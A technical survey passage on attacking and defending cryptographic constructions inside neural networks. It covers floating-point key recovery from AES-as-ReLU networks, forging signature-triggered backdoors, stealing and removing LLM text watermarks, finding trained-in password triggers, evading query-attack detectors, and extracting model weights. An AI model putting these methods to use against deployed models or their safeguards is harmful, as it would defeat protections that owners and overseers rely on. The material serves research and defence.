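The security proof shows that anyone can work out the network's answer to a real-valued query from at most one ordinary encryption. If the query is in the danger zone, the answer is all zeros. Otherwise STEP rounds the query to a string of bits, and the answer is that string's encryption minus a mask that anyone can compute from the query without the key. Real-valued queries therefore reveal nothing more to an attacker than the same number of binary queries would, and the network is as secure as AES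 is on bits. Fractions that reach the inner network can't affect the final output, so the proof doesn't depend on how that network treats them.

The repair also works for any other cipher and adds little overhead. It adds a fixed number of layers, and the number of extra neurons grows in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. In the researchers' benchmark, the protected network took 2.8% longer than the unprotected one to encrypt a single block, and 0.3% longer for 10,000 blocks. Decrypting 10,000 blocks took 11 milliseconds, compared with 539 milliseconds for a run of the language model GPT-2 Large.

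Gerault and colleagues suggest that the method could also stop attackers from extracting ordinary trained weights. But it only suits networks whose inputs are meant to be bits. Photographs consist largely of intermediate shades, so the mask would blank out nearly all of them.

### A proof about real numbers, run on a computer

Schneier's blog post *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025) reproduced the abstract of an early version of this work. In the comments, Clive Robinson objected that actual networks run on digital hardware, which uses a finite set of values in place of the real numbers. This does little to weaken the attack, which works with perturbations as coarse as 0.1. It matters more for the proof, which assumes exact arithmetic.

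Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, used this gap to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen queries, one for each bit of the key. The attack uses an input value that the repaired network should round to a bit but doesn't. Such values exist in all four number formats they tested (two 16-bit, one 32-bit and one 64-bit).

Computers store these numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In the standard 16-bit format, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 0.25 apart. Suppose an attacker sends 300 in place of a bit. The computer subtracts ⅓ and rounds the result from 299.667 to 299.75. It also subtracts ⅔ from 300 and rounds the result from 299.333 to 299.25. The difference is 0.5, which STEP multiplies by three, so it outputs 1.5 instead of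 1.

The four terms in RECT now cancel (300 − 299.75 − 299.25 + 299 = 0), so the mask doesn't detect the error. The network therefore passes 1.5 to the XOR, which returns 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1. The cipher is again working with numbers that aren't bits, and this time the mask doesn't blank out the result.

Higher precision only moves the problem to larger numbers. The gap between adjacent numbers is also 0.25 from about 2.1 to 4.2 million in the 32-bit format, and at around 10¹⁵ in the 64-bit format. An attacker who can send any number the format allows can send one that large. By contrast, attacks that extract ordinary trained weights typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), so lower precision hinders them.

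Kim and Lee block their own attack by adding a clamp before STEP that keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 in the number format the network uses. In 16-bit arithmetic, the earlier formula ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) returns 2 when x is 2,050, because the format can't represent 2,049 and the computer rounds it to 2,048. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but its result stays between 0 and 1 regardless of rounding.

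The clamp is a patch against one known attack on real machines. It leaves the proof over the real numbers intact but doesn't extend it to floating point. Numbers such as ⅓ have no exact binary representation, so STEP and the mask always differ slightly from the functions in the proof. Whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision remains an open question.

### The other half of an AES-256 key

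The attacks on the natural implementation recover the first round key. In AES-128, this is the entire key. In AES-256, the key consists of the first two 128-bit round keys, so an attacker who has the first still lacks 128 bits, which is too many to guess.

The second round key is harder to recover. The attacker sets the inputs of the first XOR directly, but those of the second come from the S-boxes and the mixing step, so she can't set one of them to −0.1 without changing the others. Kim and Lee refine the S-box test, in which a small change disappears if the output is zero, and combine it with a search for collisions among chosen plaintexts. They recover the second round key of an unprotected AES-256 network in about 2³⁹ queries, which gives them the rest of the key.

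The attack would take roughly 550 billion queries. The basic network in Gerault and colleagues' benchmark encrypted about 2.4 million blocks a second in large batches. At that rate, the queries would take between two and three days. A service could make this impractical by limiting queries or charging for them, but a longer key is no longer enough to protect against someone who has the device.

Kwangjo Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports an attack that needs far fewer queries. In tests on 1,000 random keys, it recovers the main key for all three AES key lengths, using a number of queries proportional to 128 times the number of rounds. That count would make sense if the attacker could slightly change the inputs to each round's XOR directly, and the paper's keywords include "synthetic oracle model". Kim and Lee stated five months later that the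 known attacks recover only the first round key. The safer estimate for an attacker who sees only the network's inputs and outputs is therefore 2³⁹.

### Forging a signature with fractions

A signature verifier has no secret to leak, but real-valued queries might make it accept something it shouldn't. For example, the corner function used as the lock for 101 outputs 1 at (1, 0, 1), but also at (2, 0, 0), which isn't a password. Similarly, a network that verifies signatures correctly on bits may accept a list of fractions that corresponds to no valid signature.

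This would undermine the proof about signature triggers, because an attacker could find an input on which the altered model differs from the original without having to forge a signature. She could then set off the backdoor without the key, and a tester with query access might discover it.

The masking repair also closes this gap, at least in exact arithmetic. A masked verifier rejects every input in the danger zone, so rounding each coordinate of any input it accepts gives a bit string with an ordinary valid signature. Anyone who can find a real-valued forgery can therefore round it to get a binary one, which the signature scheme rules out.

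One remaining difference from the binary case is that a single signature covers every input that rounds to the same bits. Someone who gets hold of one triggered input can make others through small changes to its numbers that don't affect the rounding, but can't transfer the trigger to a different loan application.

### Who can send a fraction?

All these attacks require control over the numbers that enter the cipher, which a text-only interface doesn't allow. A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, so the user can only choose from a finite set of these lists and can't replace a bit with 0.3 or 300.

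An attacker can send a wider range of values when the input is an image. Many image classifiers scale each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, to the range from 0 to 1. If a cipher inside the network took these scaled values as its bits, a user could send 1/255 instead of 0, or 254/255 instead of 1. She couldn't send a negative number such as −0.1, but the S-box attack doesn't need one. An interface that accepts raw lists of floating-point numbers is the most exposed, and is the only one of these interfaces that would accept a value like 300.

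The attacks on AES also depend on what the service returns, because the attacker must detect small changes in the ciphertext. A service that rounded each output to a bit would hide the smallest changes, though larger ones might still be detectable.

The simplest defence is ordinary code that rejects any input other than 0 or 1 before it reaches the network. A program can do this exactly, even though a ReLU network can't.

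Some designers have reasons to keep everything inside the network. Jin, Ma and Lin (2025) translated several ciphers into neural-network models for speed, and made AES encryption up to 4.09 times faster. Gerault and colleagues expect that chips built for neural networks, such as ones that compute with light, may become widespread, and that people will want to use them to check whether a prompt comes from an authorised user or to train on encrypted data. Such a chip may have no convenient place for a separate check, so the designer would have to rely on the mask and the clamp.

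Neither protects the key from someone who has the network's file. In the natural implementation, the key bits are constants in the XOR neurons, so anyone who knows the layout can read them without sending a query.

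## Do secret keys help when no hard problem stands behind them?

Many keyed models contain no cipher or signature scheme. Their designers choose a secret setting, count how many settings an attacker would have to try, and check that some known attacks fail. There is no proof that breaking such a model is as hard as solving a known hard problem, so the model is secure only as long as nobody finds a shortcut. Some early examples come from network security, where researchers found shortcuts.

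### Keyed intrusion detectors

A network anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet looks unusual. An attacker who knows how it works can disguise an attack by adding normal-looking bytes. KIDS, a keyed intrusion detection system from 2010, was meant to prevent this. It splits each packet into words and scores how usual they are. Its key is the set of byte values that separate words, so an attacker without the key doesn't know where the words begin and end.

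A byte has 256 possible values, so there are up to 2²⁵⁶ possible sets of separators. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) nevertheless recovered the key in two settings with few queries.

So few queries can be enough because KIDS lets an attacker test each byte value separately, the same weakness as in the lock that reports how many characters are right. Suppose she knows two words that are common in normal traffic and can see the anomaly score. She joins the words with the byte she wants to test. If that byte is a separator, the detector finds two familiar words. Otherwise it finds one long, unfamiliar word and gives a higher score. At one query per value, she would have the whole key after 256 queries.

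Anagram, another detector, looks for short runs of bytes that are rare in normal traffic. Its randomised version uses a secret mask to decide how it processes each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) describes how an attacker who can send inputs of her choice for a short time can efficiently recover the mask. Once she knows it, she can evade the detector more easily than if it had no mask. This is probably because the mask breaks up the runs of bytes that would reveal an attack, so an attacker who knows where the breaks fall can arrange her bytes around them.

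### Scrambling the pixels

Researchers later tried secret keys as a defence against adversarial examples. Taran and colleagues trained classifiers on images shuffled with a secret key, and tested them on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The attacks raised an ordinary digit classifier's error rate from about 1% to between 92% and 100%. The classifier trained on shuffled digits had an error rate of between 9% and 18% under attack. For clothing, the error rate under attack was between 12% and 28% with shuffling, compared with 61% to 100% without it.

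All these attacks use gradients, which an attacker calculates from a network's weights to decide how to change each pixel. Taran and colleagues let their attacker send images to the defended classifier and read the labels, but gradient attacks don't use those labels. They mention two attacks that need no gradients, but leave testing such attacks to future work.

Shuffling a whole image also destroys the shapes that a classifier relies on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that it reduced accuracy to 65% on CIFAR-10 and to 10% on ImageNet. Their own method divides the image into small blocks and changes every block in the same secret way. A block of 4 by 4 pixels holds 48 colour values, from 0 to 255. They tried three transformations:

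- Pixel shuffling rearranges the 48 values.
- Bit flipping picks a secret half of the positions and replaces each value v there with 255 − v.
- FFX encryption also picks a secret half, but replaces the values using a lookup table that a cipher generates.

They then ran three attacks that need only a model's answers. The one-pixel attack changed up to ten pixels, and the other two, NATTACK and SPSA, could change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

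| Transformation | Accuracy without attack | One-pixel success | NATTACK success | SPSA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45% | 79.90% | 99.90% | 100.00% |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 5.00% | 0.20% | 3.00% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 5.30% | 0.20% | 4.29% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 3.90% | 2.10% | 2.45% |

On ImageNet, the keyed models were about 72% accurate, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary model, and none of the three attacks succeeded more than 6.3% of the time.

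### Whose key did the attacker use?

AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. They specify that "the attacker queries the protected model with their key", meaning a key of the attacker's own. The table therefore seems to show that the keyed models resist only attackers with this limited query access.

The model is nearly useless with the wrong key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) reports average accuracies of 20% for shuffling, 12.5% for bit flipping and 18% for FFX encryption, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attacker was therefore trying to fool a model that was already wrong most of the time. The success rates measure how often the attacker's images also fool the model under the correct key.

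Whether this test is realistic depends on who holds the key. AprilPyone and Kiya suggest two arrangements. In the first, proposed for self-driving cars, the provider keeps the key and the system applies it to every image. The attacker's queries are therefore also processed with the correct key, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker with ordinary query access. In the second, proposed for online vision services, users supply the key. Here the experiment covers an outsider who has to guess the key, but not a dishonest customer who has been given it.

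AprilPyone and Kiya also tried to find the key by trial and error, assuming an attacker who has the weights. The attacker starts with a random pattern, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the model becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. Bit flipping has about 3.2 × 10¹³ possible patterns, but ten rounds of swaps got close enough to the right one for 78% of the resulting attacks to succeed. Accuracy rises as the pattern improves, so the attacker can use it to guide the search, just as she could use the count of correct characters.

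They conclude that this search requires the weights. But where users supply the key, an attacker could also run the search by sending queries. She knows how her own key changes an image, so she can alter the image beforehand to cancel that change and apply the pattern she wants to test. Ten rounds over all 1,128 pairs of positions, with 128 images per pair, would take about 1.4 million queries.

The same search failed against shuffling and FFX encryption, with attack success below 4%. That result rules out only one simple method, and a better one may exist. Kiya and colleagues also propose using the transformations to make a stolen model useless without the key. By their measure, bit flipping does this best because it leaves the lowest accuracy without the key, but it is also the only one of the three whose pattern the simple search recovered.

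### Finding the direction without the key

An attacker who wants to cause a wrong answer doesn't need the key if her queries pass through the secret transformation. Let f be the network and T the transformation. She sends an image x and receives F(x) = f(T(x)). She can estimate the gradient of F from the answers to her queries, even though she can't calculate it without the key.

A network might compute the score 3a − b from a two-pixel image, with a key that swaps the pixels before they reach it. If an attacker raises the first pixel of her image by 0.1, the score falls by 0.1. If she raises the second by 0.1, the score rises by 0.3. She can therefore tell that raising the first pixel and lowering the second will lower the score, without knowing that the key swaps them.

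Testing every pixel of a photograph in turn would take too many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, instead change all the pixels at once in a random direction u, then make the opposite change and compare the scores. After trying n such directions, they estimate the gradient as

g ≈ (1/n) Σ uᵢ × [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ,

where σ is a small step size. Directions that change the score a lot count for more in the average. The attacker moves the image a little according to the estimate, and repeats the process from there.

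Against ordinary, unkeyed networks, this method made the classifier give a wrong answer chosen in advance for 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, using an average of 4,910 queries per image. On ImageNet it succeeded for 99.2% of images, with an average of 24,780 queries. When the attacker could see only the ten highest of 1,000 scores, the average rose to about 104,000. Earlier methods of this kind had needed millions of queries for an ImageNet classifier. NIST puts the number for recent attacks at under 1,000.

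For this to work on a keyed model, the attacker's queries must go through the same key as the input she wants misclassified. The scores must also respond to small changes consistently enough for her to estimate which direction to move the input. She needs enough queries, and the network behind the key must be easy to fool with small changes.

Shuffling and bit flipping don't interfere with any of these conditions. Shuffling moves a change to another pixel, and bit flipping reverses its sign, but neither alters its size. So if a small change to the scrambled image fools the network, an equally small change to the original does too. The 78% success rate with a nearly correct bit-flipping pattern also shows that the network behind the key is fragile.

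FFX encryption is a harder case because it may turn colour values of 100 and 101 into very different numbers, which could make the estimated slope meaningless at positions that use the lookup table. But half the positions in each block skip the table, and small changes there stay small. An attacker might also use random search, which tries changes, keeps those that help, and doesn't need a smooth slope. This argument gives a strong reason to expect attacks on shuffling and bit flipping to succeed, and a weaker one for FFX encryption.

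Hiding the scores makes an attack slower. An attacker who sees only labels can start with an image that already gets the wrong answer she wants and move it towards the image she wants to disguise. She finds a point next to the boundary between the two answers by repeatedly halving the distance between two images with different labels. She then tries small random changes at that point and averages the ones that keep the wrong answer, which shows her which way the boundary faces. She moves accordingly and repeats the process. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) puts the total for query attacks, both score-based and label-only, at between 10³ and 10⁶ queries.

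### Limits, noise and repeated queries

The defender can try to prevent these queries or make them uninformative. Limiting the number of queries per account makes an attack harder, but Li and colleagues assume that a serious attacker has many accounts and internet addresses. Ilyas and colleagues point out that limits don't apply if the attacker can take the system apart and feed signals to it directly. She could do this with a self-driving car, which is AprilPyone and Kiya's example of a system whose provider keeps the key.

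Other defences make the scores misleading. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) compared several of these under Square Attack, a strong random-search method, with 2,500 queries per image. The attack tries to reduce the *margin*, which is the score of the original answer minus the highest score of any other answer. When the margin becomes negative, the model's answer changes.

An earlier defence, AAA-linear, reports a rising margin when the true margin is falling, except for jumps at regular intervals. It works well until the attacker notices that her attack is not making progress and starts looking for higher reported margins instead. Fu and colleagues tested this tactic and two others that sometimes accept apparently worse images. The table gives the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier on images it originally classified correctly.

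| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most damaging of the four tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to the input | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA-linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The new method, Dashed Line Defense, makes the reported margin switch repeatedly between two lines, one that rises with the true margin and one that falls as the true margin rises. Fu and colleagues prove that if the model's scores change slowly enough, an attacker who accepts only lower reported margins will almost certainly get stuck, even with unlimited queries. They argue that the attacker can't tell which line she is on.

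However, an attacker who knows the settings can work out the true margin from the reported one. With the settings from the experiment, a true margin L between 0 and 6 is reported as either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L. Only the first formula can give a value above 1.8, and only the second can give a value below it. A reported margin of 4 therefore means a true margin of about 3.1, and a reported margin of 1 means a true margin of about 2.7. The pattern repeats every 6 units, so the attacker can undo the defence with simple arithmetic and then run the standard attack. None of the four tactics in the table undoes the defence this way.

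The defence therefore has, in effect, a key of two numbers, the interval of 6 and the setting of 0.3 that fixes the two lines. An attacker could probably estimate both by changing an image gradually and watching where the reported margin jumps. Fu and colleagues also exclude label-only attacks, because their method never changes the label.

Blacklight, a system by Li and colleagues, detects query attacks by looking for long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely send. It stores a fingerprint of each query, made with one-way hash functions, and flags new queries whose fingerprints overlap too much with an old one. It detected most of the tested attacks within two to six queries. When it also rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded.

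The hash functions stop an attacker from working backwards from a fingerprint, but she only needs her queries to look different from one another. A later attack does this by replacing the border of each image while it searches for changes to the centre, then restoring the original border. Detectors of this kind still make attacks harder, and may work better when combined with other defences.

### Two ways to watermark text

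A text watermark is a secret pattern in a language model's word choices that lets the key holder recognise the model's output. Two well-known designs use a keyed function to create the pattern, but only one has a proof that people without the key can't detect it.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that uses a secret key and the previous token to choose a "green" part of the vocabulary. The model adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before choosing the next one. To check a text, the key holder counts its green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

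The green list after a given token is always the same, so an attacker can learn it. She collects many outputs and compares how often each word follows, for example, "the" with how often it does in ordinary text. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token relative to a red one by e², or about 7.4, so she can soon tell from common word pairs which tokens are green. She can learn the lists this way even if a pseudorandom function generates them and keeps the key safe.

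Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, used this kind of approximation to forge and remove watermarks. Both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, for under $50 in queries. A forged watermark works on the detector like a trigger on a backdoor, and the attacker can make new ones without recovering the detector's key.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, avoid the bias. They treat text as a string of bits, and the model gives each bit a probability p of being 1. Ordinary sampling draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked model follows the same rule but computes u with a pseudorandom function of the key, the bit's position and a string r. Each bit still has the probability the model gave it.

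If r were always the same, the model would give the same answer whenever it got the same prompt, and anyone could notice. The model therefore makes truly random choices at the start of each answer until they contain enough randomness that this opening almost certainly won't recur, and then uses the opening as r. The inputs to the pseudorandom function are then practically always new.

If u were truly random, the watermarked model's answers would have the same distribution as the unwatermarked model's. So anyone who could efficiently tell the two models apart, even after choosing many prompts, could also tell the pseudorandom function from a random one. Undetectability therefore needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist. It holds against testers who can query the model but have neither the key nor access to the detector.

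To check a text for the watermark, the key holder recomputes each u and scores the corresponding bit as ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Without a watermark, the average score is 1 per bit. With one, a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 scores about 1.69 on average, while a bit to which the model assigned probability 1 still averages 1. A recitation of the alphabet therefore can't carry a watermark, which can show up only in text where more than one continuation was plausible.

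Editing can remove an undetectable watermark. If someone changes a word in the opening, r changes, and none of the later values of u match. Christ, Gunn and Zamir give a version that can detect the watermark in a long enough unedited passage from an answer, but a thorough paraphrase leaves no such passage. They also show that a user who can make the model continue any given text can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting the answer one token at a time.

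*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs undetectable watermarks that survive random changes to a constant fraction of the text. The construction needs stronger assumptions than one-way functions, such as the hardness of solving linear equations over bits when some of the answers are wrong. The guarantee covers random changes, so it doesn't extend to someone who deliberately rewrites a text to remove its watermark.

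### Passwords trained into a model

A developer can also add a key to a model through training alone. She might train a language model to answer well if the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise, or to switch to some hidden behaviour when it receives a secret phrase. Training finds some rule that separates the examples with the password from those without it, so she doesn't write the check herself.

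The model may not require an exact match, however long the password is. Suppose the password has 32 characters with 16 possible values each, and no other training example resembles it. A model that checks only the first four characters would do just as well in training as one that checks all 32. An attacker would then need at most 65,536 guesses. The developer can add near misses to the training data, but they will cover only a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings. The model's scores may also shift gradually as more characters match, which would let an attacker find the password piece by piece.

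There is no sign that training can produce a check as strong as a cipher, and attempts to train networks to compute AES have failed. Gradient descent makes small changes that each reduce the average error. With a good cipher, getting closer to the correct key doesn't reduce the error, because a nearly correct key produces output that looks as random as any other wrong key's. Gradient descent can find only rules for which partial progress is detectable, and an attacker with query access also looks for partial progress.

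This doesn't prove that every trained-in password is easy to find. The attacker searches through inputs, while training searches through weights, and one search may be much harder than the other. But the developer can't rely on the strength of any cipher, and her only evidence that nothing else works as the password is her own tests. Even if the model accepts only an exact match, anyone who sees the password once can reuse it in any prompt.

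## Can an attacker copy the model through its answers?

In an ordinary network the weights are the secret, and the owner hopes that users can't work them out from the answers. Cryptographers test a cipher by asking whether someone who chooses its inputs can recover the key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) applies this test to neural networks, treating the weights as the key. When small ReLU networks returned exact scores, the attack recovered their weights to about eight decimal places or better.

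### Finding neurons by their kinks

A ReLU neuron is on when the sum inside it is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, the network's output changes linearly with its input. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, and an attacker can work out the neuron's weights from this kink.

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 6).

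The attacker knows this layout but none of the numbers. She holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁. The output stays at 0 until x₁ = 1, then rises with slope 3 until x₁ = 3 and with slope 1 after that. She can find both kinks by binary search, because an interval must contain a kink if the slope differs at its two ends. She then measures the slope on each side of each kink, first along x₁ and then along x₂.

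| Kink | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ | Ratio of the changes | Recovered neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 6/3 = 2 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 to 1 | 6 to 7 | 1/(−2) = −½ | x₁ − ½x₂ − 3 |

The first neuron is active on both sides of the second kink, so its contribution cancels when she subtracts the slopes. This leaves the second neuron's weights, both multiplied by the same outgoing weight, which drops out of their ratio. The sum inside a neuron is zero at its kink, so she can solve for the bias. Her version of the second neuron is half the size of the original, which she can correct later.

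She still doesn't know which side of its kink each neuron is on for, because −x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 would switch at the same places as x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. To settle this for the first neuron, she starts from (1, 0) and moves a little each way along a line that leaves the second neuron's sum unchanged. The output rises to 1.5 at (1.1, 0.2) but stays at 0 at (0.9, −0.2), so the neuron is on at (1.1, 0.2). Once she has both signs, she solves for the outgoing weights and gets 3 and −2. The second weight is −2 instead of the original −1 because her second neuron is half as large as the original.

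In a deeper network, the attacker also finds kinks from later layers. She can tell them apart because two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weight ratios. The ratios from a later neuron rarely repeat, since they depend on which earlier neurons are on. She keeps the ratios that repeat, uses them to compute the first layer herself, and then attacks the second layer as if it were the first. On average, half the neurons in a layer are off at any given point, and the weights attached to them are hidden there, so she has to combine partial results from several kinks.

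Carlini and colleagues report these results, where 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | about 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

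The 100,480-parameter network, trained on handwritten digits, took less than an hour to copy. The deeper networks in the table are much smaller, partly because rounding errors grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can ruin the third. The attack therefore includes a step that doubles the number of correct bits in the layers recovered so far.

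They also assumed, in the attacker's favour, that she knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and sees the full output in 64-bit precision.

### What happens to a secret pixel order

Extraction of this kind defeats some secret input transformations without finding their keys. Suppose the owner shuffles each image before it reaches the network. Shuffling is a linear map P, so a first layer with weights W computes WPx from the user's image x. The attacker recovers the product WP without learning P, and her copy works on unshuffled images. Bit flipping, which replaces a value v with 255 − v, only changes the signs of some weights and shifts the biases, so her copy can absorb it in the same way. The lookup table in FFX encryption is harder to absorb because it isn't linear.

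AprilPyone and Kiya used these transformations to protect ImageNet classifiers that are far larger than any network in the table, so the 2020 attack would not have worked on them without changes. But that is because of the classifiers' size and design, and the key does not make the attack any harder.

### Working from labels alone

Another weakness of the 2020 attack is that its simple test for a neuron's sign requires control over the other neurons in the layer, which the attacker usually loses in deeper networks. The attacker must then try every combination of signs, which is 2ⁿ for n neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), presented at Eurocrypt 2024, removes this search. The attacker changes the input in a direction chosen to affect one neuron much more than its neighbours. If the neuron is on, the change passes through to later layers, so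 on average the output moves more on that side of the kink. The researchers tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with about 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers, but recovered only the signs and relied on the 2020 method for the rest.

Both attacks need scores. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't measure a slope, and can't see most kinks because the label is the same on both sides. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2025) describes an attack that works with labels alone. The attacker follows the boundary between two labels, which bends only where a neuron switches.

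Suppose the two-neuron network outputs "low" when f is below 6, "high" when f is above 21, and "medium" in between. The boundary between "low" and "medium" bends at (3, 0), and the boundary between "medium" and "high" bends at (4, 2). The line through these two points, 2x₁ − x₂ − 6 = 0, is where the second neuron switches. With d inputs, each bend is a flat surface of d − 2 dimensions, and two bends usually determine the (d − 1)-dimensional surface on which a first-layer neuron switches.

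To find the sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend and measures how far she gets before a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. Later neurons change about 1.2 times as fast, on average, on the side where the target neuron is on, so the walk on that side tends to be shorter. She repeats this at many bends and takes a majority vote.

The test network had 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers, and it classified CIFAR-10 images with 52% accuracy. The best earlier method would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps, and its inventors had tried it on at most four neurons. The new attack recovered most weights with at least 18 bits of precision.

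The experiment supports each step of the attack, but the researchers didn't carry out the whole attack through an interface that returns only labels. They attacked each layer as if they had already recovered all the earlier ones perfectly, and they calculated some slopes directly from the network instead of finding them through queries. They also left out the time needed to sort about a million bends by neuron, which they estimate would take weeks if done naively. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) identify this sorting step as the main practical bottleneck and replace the geometry with algebra to speed it up.

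### Neurons that never switch off

In the two-neuron example, the label boundaries show where the second neuron switches but not where the first one does. The first neuron is on along the entire length of both boundaries, so neither has a bend marking where it turns off.

The Eurocrypt 2025 attack runs in polynomial time only if a polynomial number of queries is enough to find bends for every neuron. Ito and colleagues show that this condition can fail in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer on images of digits and clothing, then fed them random inputs. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was hardest to turn on and the one that was hardest to turn off. The chance that a random input would turn the first on or the second off fell exponentially with depth. Finding a bend for such a neuron can therefore take exponentially many queries, so hard-label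 extraction doesn't always run in polynomial time.

An attacker can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on, called *persistent*, feeds into every later layer. In one experiment, leaving out a single persistent neuron in the ninth layer made the recovered weights of the tenth layer wrong, and collecting more bends reduced the error only up to a point.

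Their method recovers the persistent neuron's effect without finding where the neuron switches. While a neuron is on, its ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the neuron just adds a linear term to the next layer. The attacker can recover this term from bends caused by neurons in that next layer. In the two-neuron example, she could replace 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) with 3(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). The scores would differ wherever the first neuron is off, but both would be zero or less there, so the label would still be "low".

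If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs while all those neurons stay on. In tests on fourth layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, the recovered mixtures matched the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. If n persistent neurons and m normally off neurons each switch state on a random input with probability at most ε, the copy is right on that input with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε.

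Depth can therefore hide a neuron's exact weights without preventing an almost perfect copy. Depth may give more protection in practice, because small numerical errors build up from layer to layer. Ito and colleagues concede that their attack and the one from Eurocrypt are both "entirely theoretical" in that they assume the attacker can locate every bend without error.

An extracted copy lacks a signature trigger for the same reason. A neuron that turns on only for a valid signature never turns on during queries from someone who can't sign.

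### Fewer assumptions

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called the use of ReLU the "only assumption fundamental to our work". The smoother functions in many newer networks, such as GELU and SiLU, lack the sharp kink that the attacker looks for in ReLU. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues still recover weights and biases from networks that use these functions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2026). The functions curve only in a narrow range and are almost straight outside it, so the attacker can compare the straight parts on either side and use higher derivatives in between. For several of them, finding a neuron's weights up to scale is easier than with ReLU. The attacker can also identify which function the network uses if the owner keeps it secret.

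Two other papers from 2026 weaken the remaining assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* covers attackers who don't know the network's layout. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Li, Gong and colleagues, extends the label-only attack to convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers.

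### Training a network to resist extraction

Kurian and Aysu (*Train to Defend*, 2025) proposed the first defence aimed specifically at these attacks. During training, they penalise the squared differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer, which makes the neurons more alike. If two neurons switch at the same point, the change in slope there mixes their contributions, so the attacker shouldn't be able to separate them. Protecting the first layer should be enough, because the attacker must recover it before the later ones.

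The penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and added no computation when the network was in use. Existing attacks extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but did not extract the protected ones within the test's 48-hour limit. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security.

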